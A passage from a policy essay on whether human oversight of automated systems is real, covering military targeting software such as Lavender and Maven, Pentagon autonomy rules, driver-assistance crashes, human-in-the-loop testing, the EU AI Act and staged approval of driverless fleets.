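At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Checking for a man's voice or name would remove women whom the software had marked by mistake. But it would catch almost no mistakes like those Abraham's sources described, in which the software marked a male police officer, a militant's brother or a man who had acquired a militant's old phone.

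The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is legitimate under international law and Israeli rules. Outsiders can't check either account. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would help settle how substantive the review was.

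If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender also complicates the claim that certification gaps keep people involved. The army measured the machine's accuracy, and people then did less checking, much as the claim predicts. But accepting one error in ten is a very weak standard for deciding whom to kill. A person stayed in the process and remained formally responsible after the army had dropped the checks that could catch mistakes.

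The Lieber Institute sees the reports as a warning for the United States, whose flexible standard could allow oversight to become nominal when targets arrive in large numbers. It notes that American doctrine and rules of engagement differ considerably from those used in Gaza, so the Israeli figures can't be applied directly to American operations.

### "The approval button alone"

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised the same concern in Congress on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as quoted in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). She told the commission that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge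 a recommendation, and that AI in Ukraine had shortened some decisions from hours to minutes.

These are nearly the same as the four conditions for substantive oversight. The testimony is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but experiments on automation bias give good reason to take it seriously.

American operations have also become much faster. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that American forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. That was ten times as many as they could process before they had the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps choose targets. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. It has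 presumably improved since then, but those results show why it matters what the human reviewers do.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer on each, because many can work in parallel and planners may have studied some targets months earlier. The time available for each target depends on how many people are doing the work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A team of 20 working 12-hour shifts and handling 1,000 targets a day would have about 14 minutes of one person's time for each, from finding the target to approving the strike. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed the targets in Iran.

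During the same campaign, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. The public evidence doesn't establish that this was a failure of AI targeting. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* notes that nobody has disclosed exactly what AI contributed. NOTUS reports that the military had labelled the school a military facility, apparently because of outdated data. According to Just Security, the latest reporting in July was that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. If that reporting is right, people had both a warning and the authority to stop the strike, and more accurate software might not have prevented it.

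### How an approval turns into a "selection"

Software like Maven can fall outside Directive 3000.09 because it produces a list of targets but doesn't engage them. When an operator approves a target on the list and fires a guided missile at it, the missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. This category doesn't depend on whether the operator studied the target for a day or accepted the software's recommendation in 20 seconds.

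In the SCHUFA case, European judges ruled that a credit score is itself the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The Pentagon's directive has no equivalent test. A weapon that found its own targets with Maven's early accuracy would have had little chance of passing the senior review, but software with the same accuracy can advise a person without facing that review. This fits the certification claim that adding a human makes a system easier to deploy. It doesn't prove that anyone designed the software as an adviser to avoid the review, since commanders have obvious uses for a tool that sorts intelligence. The strikes must still comply with the law of war.

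There are two main proposals for closing the gap. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to any software agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator". The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill is broader. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the draft would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force.

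| System | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | CSIS definition | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks targets by itself | Covered | Covered | Already covered by the directive |
| Software that picks targets and sends drones to attack them without asking anyone | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| Software that recommends targets for a person to approve | Not covered as a weapon | Not covered, as worded | Covered |

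The bottom row describes how militaries say they use such software today. The CSIS definition does not cover this use, because a system that waits for approval needs further intervention by an operator, however brief. CSIS also writes that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within the directive's scope, so it may intend something wider than its definition. It is mainly concerned with the near future, when it expects such software to run attacks without a person in the loop.

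The House draft would cover Maven and anything like Lavender. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be a "big change". But a rule covering everything that materially influences a decision could also apply to weather forecasts and fuel-planning tools that use AI, and officials may not be able to review so many systems well. Extending the directive would also apply its vague central phrase to more systems. The Senate's version of the bill would forbid planning attacks with AI unless "appropriate levels of human judgment" are part of the process, and NOTUS points out that the text doesn't specify what that judgment would look like.

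### The military's defence

Militaries can reply that the person at the screen is only one safeguard among several. Lawyers review a weapon before it reaches the field, legal advisers help commanders assess targets, rules of engagement limit what anyone may attack, and commanders answer for the result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco record that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

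These safeguards can prevent some errors that a lone operator can't. A legal adviser who looks at the original intelligence may catch a mistake that both the software and the operator missed. Rules of engagement can exclude whole classes of dangerous attacks without anyone having to notice an error in time. But the checks are only partly independent. A lawyer, an operator and a program that all rely on the same outdated map will probably identify the same wrong building. Clark also observes that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise. Replacing 2,000 people with 20 removes many of those checks, even if the remaining 20 have the same formal duties.

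Accountability gives a commander a reason to take care, but it doesn't provide more time or information. Accountability is also less certain than the principle suggests, as the Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down Flight 655.

A stronger argument is that people make terrible mistakes without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had the authority to make the decision and as much information as a ground commander could expect. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

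Requiring a person to approve each shot can also make decisions worse if that person has only seconds to decide. A commander who sets limits on the target, area and time in advance, with legal advice, may exercise better judgment than an exhausted operator approving the fiftieth strike of the night. Small Wars Journal (2026) defends this kind of autonomy, "bounded in advance by human command", and warns that restraint that only slows American forces could cause more harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require human control, but its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy.

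The strength of that case depends on where the weapon operates. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify, but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Horowitz draws a similar distinction between clean and cluttered battlefields, and the problem of specifying a pedestrian is similar too. Flight 655 supports the argument for machines in open skies, because people got the airliner's altitude wrong even though Aegis had it right. The Patriot deaths count against that argument, because the software misidentified aircraft that were also in the sky.

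## How could regulators make oversight real or certify systems without it?

Before the invasion of Iraq, a test with staged false alarms might have shown how readily Patriot crews would fire at a friendly aircraft. Regulators could require a similar test wherever a safety assessment relies on human oversight. They could also stop relying on that oversight and approve the machine in stages, starting where its mistakes would do the least harm.

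### Testing the person and the machine together

Suppose a carmaker claims that drivers catch at least 90% of its Level 2 system's dangerous failures. Testers could check this by staging one failure for each driver and counting the misses. By the same reasoning as the 3/p rule, 29 drivers are enough for 95% confidence if they all catch the failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Each miss raises the number of drivers needed.

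| Claimed catch rate | Drivers needed if nobody misses | If one misses | If two miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The maker should plan for misses, because drivers who catch 95% of failures have only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row.

Recruiting a few hundred drivers costs far less than driving 275 million miles. Staging several failures for each driver would be cheaper still, but it would inflate the result. Suppose 30 drivers face ten failures each. They catch 72% of the first ones, the share on the Swedish test track. After that they expect trouble and catch 98% of the rest. The testers would report a catch rate of 95%, even though unsuspecting drivers catch only 72%. The same bias arises if people guess the purpose of the study. Testers can reduce it by counting only each driver's first failure, disguising the purpose,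 and letting people use the car for several weeks beforehand so they settle into their usual habits.

A regulator that demanded a fixed catch rate would also give makers a reason not to improve their machines, since operators relax as failures become rarer. A machine that fails once in 10 million hours, with operators who catch 90% of its failures, has a tenth as many accidents as one that fails once in 100,000 hours with operators who catch 99%. Yet only the more dangerous machine would pass a 99% test. Regulators would do better to limit the accident rate of the person and machine together, using the measured catch rate to calculate it.

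A test of human supervisors holds only for the workload tested. Koopman points out that a company could have one remote supervisor watch ten cars at once and still call the system Level 2. If each supervisor in the test watched one car, the approval should allow only one car per supervisor. An army could limit target reviews in the same way. An officer who catches planted errors when given ten minutes per target may catch hardly any in 20 seconds, so the army should test officers at the pace it expects in war.

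### What a driver-monitoring standard would add

American rules don't require Level 2 cars to monitor their drivers. After investigating the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require it. Monitoring systems would have to add up short glances away from the road, the pattern in the San Antonio crash, and distinguish a driver watching the road from one staring at a phone held in the same line of sight, as in Philadelphia. The board also wanted Level 2 cars to record their alerts and faults, and to automatically notify the manufacturer of crashes that it must report. The board had asked for standardised data in 2017 and classed the government's response as unacceptable.

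These requirements would fix known gaps, but like Euro NCAP's rule, they measure where drivers look, not whether they react. A standard could therefore test drivers with a staged hazard while the monitoring is on, and require a minimum share of them to avoid it. Small improvements to existing products may not be enough to pass. The board concluded that both BlueCruise crashes would have happened even with an updated version of the system, according to CBT News.

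### What 41 oversight policies left out

Governments often assume that officials will catch an algorithm's mistakes, much as carmakers assume that drivers will catch a car's. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely. None of the 41 requires anyone to test people and the algorithm together before an agency adopts it.

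The counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern controversial American risk-assessment tools that Green sought out. The evidence on how well people oversee algorithms matters more. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms, but typically to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released. A court could therefore override algorithms often and make worse decisions.

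Green also cites a more encouraging case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of an algorithm's errors. So oversight can work, but an agency can't assume it will work in its own offices.

Green proposes that agencies justify in writing their decision to use an algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. Otherwise, the human's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

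| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit | People decide alone |

Where people and software would work together, developers would first run experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would put this evidence in its report, which the public or an elected body would have to approve before the agency could use the algorithm. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a local model for this approval. City departments there have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology since 2018. After adopting an algorithm, the agency would keep tracking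 how often staff overrode it.

The proposal's main strength is that an agency can't justify a weak algorithm by adding a person. If tests show that the person adds nothing, the agency has to defend the algorithm on its own merits or give it up. But tests and public reviews take time and money, and city councillors may struggle to judge the statistics. Public approval would also be hard to apply to weapons, because armies keep their test results secret. A legislature's defence committees could review the results instead, though the public would have to trust those committees.

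### When the EU's oversight duties will apply

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI, including many systems for hiring, credit and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

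Article 14 is more specific than most of the policies Green surveyed, and it addresses information and authority well. But it doesn't set a minimum catch rate or expressly require developers to measure the rate.

Its strictest rule covers software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each independently caught 80% of false matches, 4% would get through, compared with 20% for one person. The real improvement may be much smaller, because a resemblance close enough to cause a false match in the software may also mislead both reviewers. Working in pairs also didn't help people in the visual-search experiments.

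Developers don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to ensure that companies had technical standards to help them comply. Those standards could still include a test of whether overseers catch errors. Even then, Article 14 wouldn't apply to Lavender or Maven, because the Act excludes military AI. The Act also largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws.

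### Should the maker answer for an inattentive driver?

Liability could enforce oversight without requiring proof before sale. When investigators blame a Level 2 crash on inattention, Koopman suggests asking whether the car detected that the driver wasn't paying enough attention, and whether the alert made the car drive more cautiously and, if the driver didn't respond, come to a safe stop. Koopman would count a failure to detect inattention as a product shortcoming that contributed to the crash, and failures too sudden for an ordinary driver to correct as design defects.

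Courts could turn this into a presumption that the product was defective unless the maker showed otherwise. The injured person now bears the burden of proof. *Driving Uncertainty*, an article on carmakers' liability, explains that product-liability claims generally require proof of a defect, and considers them unpromising for people hurt by partly automated cars. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) call for clear limits on when a supervising human counts as negligent. Otherwise, they argue, the complexity of shared control could shield manufacturers from claims they ought to pay.

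Some drivers are to blame for their crashes, so a presumption of defect should give way to evidence of driver fault. In 2026 a Tesla in Texas left the road and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

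The pedal data may not settle who is responsible, though. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) compares the crash with the one in Key Largo, where the driver's foot was also on the accelerator. There the car had detected that it was leaving the drivable area, but it neither warned the driver nor braked. Courts can blame a driver for speeding and still ask why the car did not respond to an obstacle it had detected. The Key Largo jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla, and Tesla has appealed.

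Carmakers might also respond to a presumption by withdrawing features that drivers like. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that some have already retreated from Level 3 because of liability, and the same could happen at Level 2. It is doubtful that this would reduce safety much. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that Level 2 is a convenience and that the documented safety gains come from other features. IIHS's crash research supports this view. A rule could exempt automatic emergency braking and apply only to cars that steer for long periods, so drivers would mostly lose comfort.

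Some drivers might replace what they lost with something worse. The company comma.ai sells a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars using its open-source software, openpilot. NHTSA is investigating openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Stricter rules would have to cover such add-ons as well as new cars.

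Another proposal, in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, would regulate a Level 2 car like a Level 3 one if it can turn at junctions or take motorway exits. The stricter rules would not apply to simple lane-keeping, and a company could not escape them by declaring that a driver is responsible. But a maker could stay below the new threshold by selling a car that drives itself to every junction and then hands over to the driver, whether or not that is the safest design.

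### What a safety case adds

All these measures assume that a person will still oversee the machine. Regulators could instead approve it without human oversight, although nobody can prove beforehand that it is safe enough. Those who do this increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California and the new UN rules for driverless vehicles both take this approach.

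The best-known standard for writing a safety case is UL 4600, which covers vehicles and other mobile machines that operate without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data and the absence of a driver to deal with faults. But UL says the standard doesn't set a pass mark, an acceptable level of risk or a benchmark for road tests. A company could therefore meet the standard with a car that a regulator should reject.

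A safety case is useful because it makes assumptions explicit, so people can check them after launch. Suppose a company assumes in its safety case that its taxis will illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in 10,000 encounters. The company can count every illegal pass. If there are too many, part of the argument was wrong, and people can find this out before a child is hurt. Such counts are called safety performance indicators, and the third edition of UL 4600 defined them more precisely, according to UL. That edition, published in March 2023, seven months before the Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the street, also added requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident.

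UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor can be an employee of the company. The company gets no certificate and does not have to announce that it complies. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that the company does not have to show its safety case to anyone outside. An in-house assessor may know the system best, but Boeing's employees knew that a pilot had taken ten seconds to respond, and the FAA apparently did not. For public approval, the authority should choose the assessor, or at least be able to read the whole safety case and the data behind it.

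### How fast should a fleet grow?

Narrow operating conditions limit the harm while evidence accumulates, but how quickly regulators expand them matters as much as where they start. Suppose a fleet has driven m miles without a serious crash. By the 3/p rule, its true crash rate could still be as high as 3/m per mile. At that rate, the fleet would have about three serious crashes if the regulator allowed another m miles before the next review, and about thirty if it allowed ten times as many. A regulator can therefore decide how many crashes it would tolerate in the worst plausible case and use that number to set the next mileage limit.

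Regulators can also put a time limit on approvals. American exemptions for vehicles that don't meet federal standards last two or three years, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). A similar limit would be useful in any staged scheme because the company would have to make its case again when the approval expired, without officials first having to find a fault and act on it.

The road-safety group Families for Safe Streets wants a much stricter final stage. Its June 2026 proposal, described in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, would require automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, on average, before full commercial deployment. Testing this for deaths would take 2.75 billion miles without a fatality, ten times the RAND figure. Waymo's published record would meet a tenfold standard for serious injuries, with 95% fewer such crashes than the benchmark, but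 not for injuries overall, where the reduction is 82%.

Waiting to deploy also has risks. If people had driven Waymo's 271.3 million miles and crashed at the benchmark rate, there would have been about 840 more injury crashes. Nobody could have known this at the start, and allowing Cruise to deploy under the same uncertainty turned out badly. Regulators therefore have a good reason to start with small deployments and expand them quickly only when the safety record is good.

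### Who bears the risk of finding out?

A staged approval is partly an experiment on the public, including pedestrians and other drivers who, unlike passengers, didn't choose to take part. A fleet that is safer on average could still shift risk from drunk drivers to children crossing the street. *AV Safety Lessons To Be Learned from 2023 experiences* (2023) includes avoiding such shifts onto vulnerable people among its lessons from San Francisco, and says that being statistically safer than human drivers isn't enough. Regulators could require separate safety figures for pedestrians, cyclists and each district, and stop an expansion if any group fares worse.

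Deploying an unfinished system with a driver is also an experiment. The owner who supervises it is in effect an untrained test driver, and the people outside the car haven't agreed to that either. But with a driver, the maker can attribute failures to the owner. Removing the driver makes it harder to shift the blame and gives the company a stronger reason to fix the system.

Both approaches depend on honest reporting, and companies that fear a suspension have a reason to hide failures. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes scholars' calls for regulators to monitor AI systems with data throughout a vehicle's life. In April 2025, the United States instead cut the crash data that companies must send to regulators, according to Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here’s Why That Matters*. Avenoso (2026) argues in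 *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that safety monitoring in Europe has not kept up with what the new cars can do.

Companies' crash reports may omit the most important information, so readers could disagree about whether the car or the driver failed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, and the Dutch approval file is also sealed. Regulators could require companies to publish such explanations as a condition of approval, and punish concealment more severely than the failure itself.
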